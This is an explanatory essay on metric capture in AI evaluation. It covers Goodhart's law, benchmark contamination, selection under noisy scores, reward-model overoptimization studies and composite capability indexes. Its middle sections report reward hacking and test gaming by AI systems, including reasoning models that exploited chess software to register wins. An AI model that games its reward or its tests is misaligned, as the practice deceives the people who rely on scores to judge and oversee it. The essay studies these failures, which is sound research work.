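# Metric capture in AI evaluation: single scores, their disclosure to those scored, and the need to revalidate them

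## Scores, the properties they stand for, and Goodhart's law

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standardized test, of how well AI systems fix bugs in real software. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. That month the benchmark's publisher, OpenAI, stopped reporting the score because it had concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

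The trouble can arise wherever a number stands in for something that is hard to observe. The construct is the property evaluators want to measure, in this case skill at software engineering without human help. They estimate it with a metric, a rule that turns observed behaviour into a score. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the system receives a fault report and the code from an open-source project, then edits the code. The edit succeeds only if it passes two sets of hidden tests, one that failed before the edit and one that already passed. Each task is an item. The benchmark has 500 items, and the share solved is a scalar score, one number for the whole system. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% when the benchmark came out.

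The scored party is whoever gains or loses by the score. Usually this is the company that built the model and publishes the score in its release announcement, but it can also be the model itself, if training rewards it for passing tests of this kind. A criterion is an outcome outside the test that the score should predict, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. It is easy to confuse with the construct, which here is the model's coding skill. Skill can't be observed directly, but accepted code can be counted with enough effort, so checking a metric eventually requires a criterion.

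In AI research, people deliberately made scores into targets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded many projects that promised a great deal. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the agency supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of an artificial visual system in one summer. By the late 1980s, DARPA wanted a way to measure progress. It began to fund work on narrow problems, with public data for building a system and a score on data not used to build it. Researchers then competed on the score, as the agency intended. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they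 are fundamentally broken but drove progress anyway.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon assigned him to study the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. As Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?*, this demand relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader measure that included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because if the relationship held, it could control the amount of money through interest rates alone.

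The equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years. Banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Narrow money, which was not the Bank's main measure, stayed close to its predicted path. Goodhart saw much the same pattern in other developed countries, where the central bank's preferred indicator almost always broke down worst.

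Goodhart presented this observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as the paper that first contained the law. Goodhart (1984) later reprinted the paper in a book.

Goodhart's law was, by Goodhart's own account, a joke in a footnote. The evidence for it was thin, drawn from a handful of countries in a few turbulent years, and critics blamed loose monetary policy for the breakdown in the measures instead. £M3, the British measure of broad money, remained useful even after it broke down. It surged and fell back before inflation did the same, which persuaded most British monetarists that broad money was still the measure to watch.

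The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related conclusion from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, whose first version dates from 1974, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it ...". One of his examples was school tests, which may be good indicators of what pupils have achieved under normal teaching. Once the scores become the goal of the teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", and the teaching gets worse.

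The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in an article that grew out of a lecture on the auditing of British universities, which she gave at Girton College, Cambridge, in March 1997. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in nearly those words a year earlier in a chapter on the history of accountability. McIntyre (2000), on a Cambridge web page about the law, already described Strathern's version as more succinct and more general than Goodhart's, and both qualities help explain why it spread.

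The general version obscures differences between the three claims. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, distinguishes the two older ones by noting that Campbell saw people exploit a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference fail because the rules had changed. British banks in 1972 responded to new rules, and an equation that economists had estimated under the old rules no longer described their behaviour. No one was paying the banks to make £M3 look good. Economists know this idea better as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust to the change. A teacher who drills a class on last year's examination paper, by contrast, is trying to raise the score itself, which is the behaviour Campbell described.

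Campbell also claimed, as Goodhart did not, that the activity being measured suffers. In AI, a benchmark could both mislead its readers and pull research effort toward whatever it rewards.

Strathern's version leaves out both the mechanism and the degree. Campbell wrote in terms of more and less, and Goodhart wrote "tend to", so both allow for a score that keeps much of its value under pressure. Strathern's "ceases" does not. Nearly every benchmark that anyone cares about is a target, so a literal reader would have to reject nearly all of them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) comes fairly close to that position. It holds that every metric decays under enough optimization pressure, although it still regards measurement as useful. Whether decay is inevitable, and how fast it happens, are empirical questions.

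### Metric capture, and the faults that resemble it

Metric capture occurs when a metric loses its link to its construct because it has become a target. The usual terms in the literature are Goodhart's law, metric gaming and benchmark overfitting, while Gasser and colleagues prefer "measurement trap". None of these terms quite fits. Goodhart's original case involved no scored party. Gaming suggests intent, which a company may lack when it merely concentrates on improving its published score, and which is awkward to ascribe to a model that training has nudged toward passing tests. Overfitting is a statistical term for fitting the peculiarities of particular data, and it covers only some of the ways a score can lose its link to its construct.

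To say that a metric has been captured is to claim that it once tracked the construct, that it now does so less well, and that pressure on the metric is the reason. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. The count becomes much less informative after the announcement, although the teacher still counts in the same way.

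Some metrics were poor from the start, often because they were chosen for convenience, and capture doesn't explain their faults. Manheim points out that the h-index, which rates scientists by how often others cite their papers, owes its form largely to the data that was available. In coding, the original SWE-bench of 2023 contained hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. When OpenAI and the benchmark's creators reduced it to items that human reviewers had passed, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%, though part of the increase may reflect an easier mix of items. OpenAI later recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which had similar defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Such defects distort a score even when nobody is trying to raise it, and they can lower it as easily as raise it.

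A metric is saturated when the top systems all score near its maximum. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, was used for some years to test new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, so it is now almost useless for ranking them. The link between the score and the construct may still be sound, since a program that reads 99.87% of the digits correctly can read digits.

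Strathern's illustration looks more like saturation than capture. Directly after the famous sentence, Strathern wrote that the more people come to expect an upper-second-class degree, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". The degree would distinguish less well between students even if all of them had learned more.

It matters which fault a test has, because the remedies differ. Better items fix a badly built test, and harder items fix a saturated one. Neither removes the pressure that captures a metric, so a replacement test may be captured too.

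Real cases usually involve a mixture of problems, as SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI blamed both defective tests that had survived the original screening and models' exposure to the answers. The second problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination alone does not establish capture, because it could have happened even if nobody had cared about the score. The items came from public code that many developers train on anyway, and OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to them. Calling the result capture would require evidence that the importance attached to the score contributed to it, for instance by making developers slower to filter out the material or leading them to tune their models to this kind of task.

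### Why validity belongs to a use

Psychologists and educational researchers distinguish several kinds of test validity. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the construct. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 Python projects, so it leaves out other programming languages and much of engineers' work. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else, such as memory of the published fix. Criterion validity is the degree to which the score predicts a separate outcome, called the criterion. An evaluator could estimate it by checking whether models with higher scores also get more of their code accepted.

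Reading through the items, the usual way to judge content validity, will not reveal capture, because the items are the same before and after the pressure begins.

Philosophers of measurement disagree about what validity is a property of. On one view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, it is a feature of the instrument: a test is valid if, for example, differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. On the argument-based account, which they take mainly from Michael Kane's work on educational testing, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of the score. They regard the two as compatible, the correspondence account describing what validity consists in and the argument-based account describing how to establish it. Their scheme for the argument-based account is short:

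M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The test gives only M(F), while A and I depend on how the reader intends to use the number.

Three assumptions are enough to conclude from a score that a model would do about as well on fresh items of the same sort: the model is independent of the test items, the items are a random sample from the population of interest, and the sample is large enough. Contamination violates the first assumption. To conclude that the model is good at programming in general, the reader must also assume that other reasonable tests would give similar results and that the tasks capture what matters in programming. A decision, such as whether to buy or release the model, needs further assumptions about costs and side effects. Kane compares these steps to the spans of a bridge, because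 a single failed step is enough to block the conclusion.

By 2019, researchers had spent years trying to raise scores on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. That year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by following the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. This evidence supports using ImageNet scores to compare models, but gives much weaker support for using them to predict how often a model will misclassify photographs in general.

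It is not clear that years of competition caused even the drop. The gap was narrower for newer and more accurate models, the opposite of what one would expect if researchers had been steadily fitting their methods to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected. This is fair evidence against taking Strathern's "ceases" literally, though it is less certain how far it applies to language models, whose training data may contain the test itself.

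Which errors matter also depends on how a score is used, so the same score can mislead two users in opposite directions. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench Verified partly for its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, and the benchmark also became standard in announcements of new models. In a safety procedure, the worse error is a score that is too low, because a dangerous capability could go unnoticed, while for a customer comparing products it is a score that is too high. Tests that reject correct repairs lower scores, so they mostly affect the safety use, and leaked answers raise scores, so they mostly affect customers.

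None of this requires a perfect metric. In the paper that contains his law, reprinted in a journal in 2011, Campbell credited psychologists with being able to distinguish degrees of validity "between total worthlessness and utter perfection", and with being willing to make critical use of measures they knew to be partly biased. Under pressure, a test's validity can change even if the test stays the same, because each use of the test relies on assumptions about the scored party's behaviour, and that behaviour responds to reward.

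Anyone who relies on a score therefore has three questions to answer. How does pressure affect the score, and under what conditions does its link to the construct weaken or hold? What difference does it make to disclose the score, the scoring rule, or the test items to the scored party? And how can one check, after the metric has been in use for a while, that it still measures its construct and predicts its criterion?

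## How rewarding a score weakens its link to the property

People put pressure on a score in two ways. They choose among candidates by score, as a company does when it releases whichever version of a model tested best, or they reward high scores, and those being scored work to get them. Choosing by score can mislead even when nobody has tried to influence the result.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the link between a score and a property can fail. They call the simplest regressional. When a score contains random error, a top score usually reflects both luck and quality, so it tends to overstate quality. For example, a developer who tests ten versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest has partly selected for luck.

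Extremal failure happens when pressure moves a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a model that learns to grade answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving higher marks for length well after extra length stops adding anything. They had seen models produce very long answers for this reason when people would have preferred short ones.

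Causal failure occurs when someone tries to raise a score by changing something that accompanies the property but doesn't cause it. People who understand a defect tend to use the right words for it, for example, but using those words doesn't produce the understanding. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a change to a system's prompt that made its explanations use the vocabulary an AI judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely.

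Adversarial failure involves another party with goals of its own. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task.

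Real cases often combine several of these. A developer who wants a high leaderboard rank is an adversarial party in this sense, and may pursue it by causal means, such as tuning the style of a model's answers.

### Choosing the highest score

The regressional effect has an exact formula in a simple case. Suppose that a candidate's score S is its true quality T plus an error E, where T and E are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. The best estimate of T from S is then a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance of T and S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is unrelated to quality, the covariance is simply var(T), and the variance of S is var(T) + var(E). This gives

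E[T | S] = S · var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

where the left-hand side is the average quality of candidates that score S.

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, luck accounts, on average, for half of a score's excess over the mean. The highest of ten normal draws lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of S is √2, so the best of ten candidates has an expected score of about 2.18 and an expected quality of about 1.09. If the error variance is 4 instead, the expected winning score rises to 3.44 and the winner's expected quality falls to 0.69. A test without error would find a candidate with an expected quality of 1.54. A noisier test therefore raises the winning score but tends to select a worse candidate. This matters when a developer tests many private variants on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best.

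But selection still improves quality here, even as the gap between score and quality widens. With both variances at 1, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates would have an expected score of about 4.58 and an expected quality of 2.29, more than twice that of the top scorer among ten.

Anyone who knows the variances of quality and test error can also correct for the gap. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The discount can change a ranking if some candidates took a noisier test. With quality variance at 1, a score of 3 on a test with error variance 4 implies an expected quality of 0.6, while a score of 2 on a test with error variance 1 implies 1.0. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour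 changes sharply outside the familiar range.

### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors do less damage to the link between score and property because very large errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as the value increases.

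Suppose a candidate scores 10, where the score is quality plus error. If quality and error are both normal with variance 1, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an average quality of 0 with an error of 10. If the probability density of large errors instead falls only with the cube of their size, an error of 10 is one-eighth as likely as an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still extremely rare. A quality of 0 with an error of 10 is then more than 30,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5.

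*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the bar for selection keeps rising, choosing by score eventually achieves nothing if the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The average quality of the candidates above the bar then returns to the average of all candidates. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the bar rises without limit.

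They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model to earn a high reward usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its outputs have changed. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model could earn an enormous reward on a tiny fraction of its outputs and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be very high and its divergence close to zero, with no real improvement.

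It is uncertain how often evaluation errors have heavy tails. A benchmark that scores programs by how many times faster they run could have them if some programs broke the timer. The share of items solved cannot, strictly speaking, because it stops at 100%, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. They examined two open reward models, which score other models' answers, by looking at the rewards for tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one distribution for random text was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers doubt is true in practice.

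Selecting for high scores can do more harm when a score's error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany low quality. Selecting for high scores then drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which candidates have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

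### Working for the score

Selection takes the candidates as they are, whereas a reward changes them. Suppose a developer earns w for each point on a benchmark. It can add q points through real improvement, at a cost of q²/2, and m points through work that raises only the score, at a cost of m²/(2k). A high k means that the developer can raise its score cheaply without improving the model. What it knows about the test affects k. The developer chooses q and m to maximise

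w(q + m) − q²/2 − m²/(2k)

The party being scored will do each kind of work until the effort needed for one more point equals the reward for that point, w. After q points of real improvement, the next takes effort q, so q = w. After m points of score-only improvement, the next takes effort m/k, so m = kw. The total score gain is w + kw, of which real improvement makes up a share of 1/(1 + k).

Now take two developers with w = 1.

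| Developer | Quality before | k | Quality after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The reward has improved both models by one point. A's model is still better, but B's now scores 1.5 points higher, so a customer who picks the model with the highest score gets the worse product.

The reversal depends on the difference in k. If both developers had the same k, their scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The reversal also depends on the stakes. A's lead in the score is 1 − 2.5w, so B overtakes A only when w is above 0.4. At w = 0.2, A would still lead by half a point.

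*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches this conclusion in a more general economic model. Each agent has a natural action, which it would take if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can go beyond that action. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

The same thing shows up in the two-developer model if many developers compete and their k is unrelated to their initial quality. The score-only part of each score is kw, so its variance is w² · var(k). The share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is therefore

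var(T) / (var(T) + w² · var(k))

With var(T) and var(k) both equal to 1, the share is 80% when w is 0.5, 50% when w is 1, and 20% when w is 2. This is the selection formula with gaming ability in place of luck. Unlike luck, a developer's gaming ability does not average out over a longer test, and its effect on scores grows with the prize.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave existing observers worse informed. A benchmark that researchers have used for years might become less useful to them once investors start to read it, because developers then have more reason to try to raise their scores.

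Even with gaming, scores can still sort everyone correctly if better agents can always raise their scores more easily, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Gaming makes scores less informative when the ability to game varies separately from quality, as with A and B.

For that situation they recommend giving the score less weight than seems warranted by the data. In their example, a decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the rule settles on a weight of 0.7, but would do better to commit to, say, 0.6. Agents would then game less, and the score would become informative enough that the estimated weight would rise to 0.75. The decision-maker has to stay at 0.6 anyway, which is hard in a competitive market. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to its rivals, and a single customer who discounted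 a benchmark that everyone else relied on would presumably lose out too. Their model also treats all effort as gaming. Where a reward also produces real improvement, as it did for A and B, lowering the weight gives up some of that improvement.

### Optimizing against a learned score

In AI, researchers can control how strongly they optimize a system for a score and observe the effects. They have mostly done this with reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a chatbot to earn high scores from it.

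Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, since both score the quality of an output. Often a single metric has served as both. In the 2010s researchers trained translation and summarization systems to score well on metrics that counted the words a text shared with a reference text. The systems learned to write text that scored highly but wasn't fluent. Later metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced the problem considerably.

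In the standard experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues wanted to compare a reward model's scores with true quality at many levels of optimization pressure. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3-type language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

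They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. Both gave the same general picture: the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gains in gold score fitted these curves:

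best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then checked it at up to 60,000, so the check was a real test of its predictions. Larger proxies and more training data both led to better results. The researchers compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

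Regressional failure can't explain the decline in true quality, because under the selection formula true quality can only rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, as the optimized answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The chess experiment suggests that such models now exist.

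The 2022 experiment left open how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The peak gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the true gain cannot exceed about

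σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), raising it further cannot increase the true reward, whatever method is used to learn from the data, and may reduce it.

More feedback therefore makes a score safer to pursue, but the gain grows slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The curve's exact shape is less certain, since a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

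Another option is to retrain the proxy on fresh feedback as the language model changes. In their 2022 work, Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that this slows overoptimization, with diminishing returns. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in every round and left the test to future work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, credits them with showing the effect, which makes it sound like an experimental result.

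Both experiments are limited because the gold model is itself a model and shares some tendencies with its proxies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) instead used legal questions with known answers. Its reward counted surface features of a good answer and did not penalize failing to commit to one. The best policy under such a reward is provably to be non-committal. On 84 held-out items, the surface features increased and true accuracy fell. The entire fall came from responses that no longer gave an answer in the required form. Among the few that still did, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than before, so the model may well have kept its legal ability but stopped giving answers that showed it.

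### Is capture inevitable?

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", and in their sense this is right, because the winner on any inexact test will, on average, be somewhat worse than its score. This doesn't make the score useless or mean that quality falls. In his later work on metric design, Manheim argues that designers can often avoid the problems metrics cause.

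*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which extreme optimization of a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the correlation between metric and goal fades to zero among the very highest scorers, yet the goal keeps improving as the selection threshold rises. This happens when errors are independent and normally distributed. Score differences among the top-scoring candidates are a poor guide to which is best, but the group as a whole is excellent. Strathern's sentence could then be true of the measure even though selecting on it still serves the goal.

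The result still holds with some dependence between quality and error. If both are normal with covariance c, the slope in the selection formula becomes (var(T) + c) / (var(T) + var(E) + 2c). The slope is negative only if var(T) + c is negative, in which case the score was negatively correlated with quality before any selection. So selection alone cannot turn a good metric into a harmful one when the variables are normal.

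*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the broadest claim of inevitability. It assumes that quality has many dimensions, that evaluation is finite, that optimization is effective, that resources are limited, and that the dimensions interact in combination. It then proves that any optimized AI system, however it is trained, will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. The result adapts a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker with several tasks neglects the unpaid ones. The assumptions are plausible for most AI tests, and the conclusion is serious for the properties a test omits, but it applies only to those properties. A coding benchmark that ignores readability may encourage unreadable programs and still be a good guide to whether programs work.

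*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that when an extremely capable agent pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes and contains too little information about what its designers want, the result tends to be catastrophe. It also proves that with the right limit on the agent's capability, the same objective produces valuable results. The paper notes that most reward hacking described so far has been benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective.

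Maier and colleagues go furthest in applying these results to real systems. They argue that no formal objective can capture everything developers want from a general-purpose AI, so nobody can know how the errors are distributed. They conclude that the strong form, in which further optimization does harm, is a plausible default. In their view, avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than quality, which they think unlikely when a score leaves so much unconstrained.

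That last condition is stricter than mathematically necessary. In the example with an error variance of 4, the error had a thicker tail than quality, yet choosing the top scorer still gave an expected quality of 0.69 instead of zero. Not knowing the distribution is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence for the worst case. The theorems about tails also describe what happens as pressure grows without limit, whereas a developer choosing among ten models applies fairly little pressure.

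Pursuing a metric clearly improves the property in some cases. Wahi gives a trivial example, a score that equals true quality plus a constant, which is wrong about every candidate but ranks them all correctly. In a more realistic case, the 2022 reward-model experiment, optimizing an imperfect proxy raised the gold score until it peaked. In actual competition on ImageNet, the models with the best scores also did best on Recht and colleagues' new images.

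Maier and colleagues have better support for their argument that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It does not show in the proxy score, which was still rising in the 2022 experiment when the gold score began to fall. The researchers saw the fall only because they had a gold model to check against. Developers of real systems have no gold model, so they would need evidence from outside the test, such as whether people accept the system's work.

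## Combining many measurements into one number

People who compare AI models usually rely on an index, a single score that combines the results of many tests. Whoever builds an index chooses the tests, puts their results on a common scale and decides how much each should count. The builder then either averages the results or fits a statistical model that treats them all as signs of one underlying ability.

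### Two ways to build an index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and their weight in the index |
|---|---|
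| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

Most of these tests give a result between 0 and 1, such as the share of tasks completed, which can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, instead gives an Elo rating of the kind chess players have, largely from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. Elo has no natural top or bottom, so Artificial Analysis converts it with

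(Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which anchors the scale at 1000, gets 0.25. Another 100 Elo points add 0.05 to the test result and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to an index that runs to 100. If the company divided by 1000 instead, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5. The choice of scale therefore acts as a second weight, one that is easy to overlook.

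The research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but it need not have taken the same tests as its rivals. At launch the index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities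 Index (ECI)*. It leaves out Elo-style tests, since the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

The ECI's weights come from fitting the model to the data, not from anyone setting them by hand. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The information a score provides about capability grows roughly with the square of the slope, so for a model near that level, and with equal noise, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much. This weighting is sensible for estimating a shared ability, but it doesn't measure how much each benchmark's tasks matter to people who use the model.

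### When the weights decide the ranking

Take three imaginary models, with results out of 100. The last column is the share of dangerous requests that each refuses.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84 | 60 | 95 |
| Q | 66 | 74 | 95 |
| R | 96 | 94 | 30 |

On the two ability tests, equal weights give P an average of 72 and Q an average of 70. A company whose staff spend 30% of their time on code and 70% on office work could reasonably weight the tests in those proportions, which would give P 67.2 and Q 71.6. P leads only if coding gets more than 43.75% of the weight. Both weightings are defensible, and better testing would not settle which to use.

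In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1% to 52.0%) and AutomationBench-AA, while Fable was ahead on AA-Briefcase and a scientific coding test. Despite the tie, someone automating work in a terminal had reason to choose Astra, and someone commissioning reports had reason to choose Fable.

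Averaging also lets strength in one property make up for weakness in another. If coding and office work are weighted 40% each and refusals 20%, R scores 82 and Q scores 75, even though R helps with 70% of dangerous requests. R's 65-point deficit on refusals lowers its index score by 13 points relative to Q's, while its 25-point advantage on the ability tests raises it by 20. The weights determine how much better at coding a model must be to offset unsafe behaviour, whether or not whoever chose them thought of them that way.

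Published company ratings also combine strong and weak results into one grade. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall C+ each. Both got a D for existential safety, but better grades in areas such as information sharing offset it.

Artificial Analysis limits this kind of trade within some tests. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out business tasks across several applications, a model that breaks any guardrail scores zero on that task. But the test makes up only 5% of the index, so a model that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most five index points. The company launched a separate Safety Index in December 2026, which keeps a model's coding skill from hiding a poor safety result.

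An index that combines ranks instead of scores has the further weakness that adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones. For example, a leaderboard might average each model's rank over three tasks. Model X beats model Y on two of them and loses on the third, so X leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Two weaker models then enter, finishing behind both X and Y on the first two tasks but between them on the third. X's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while Y's average is still 1.67, so Y leads even though neither model's answers have changed.

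This problem extends beyond averaging ranks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and ignoring irrelevant candidates, unless it copies one of the rankings.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted in response to changes that should not matter. The documentation for their software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), gives adding weak models as an example. Benchmarks usually combine tests because the tests cover different things, but Zhang and Hardt found the combined ranking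 least stable in that case.

The two indexes above do not average ranks. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, so models added later cannot change that rating. Epoch AI refits all its data together and warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when the model's own results have not changed.

### What happens to properties outside the index

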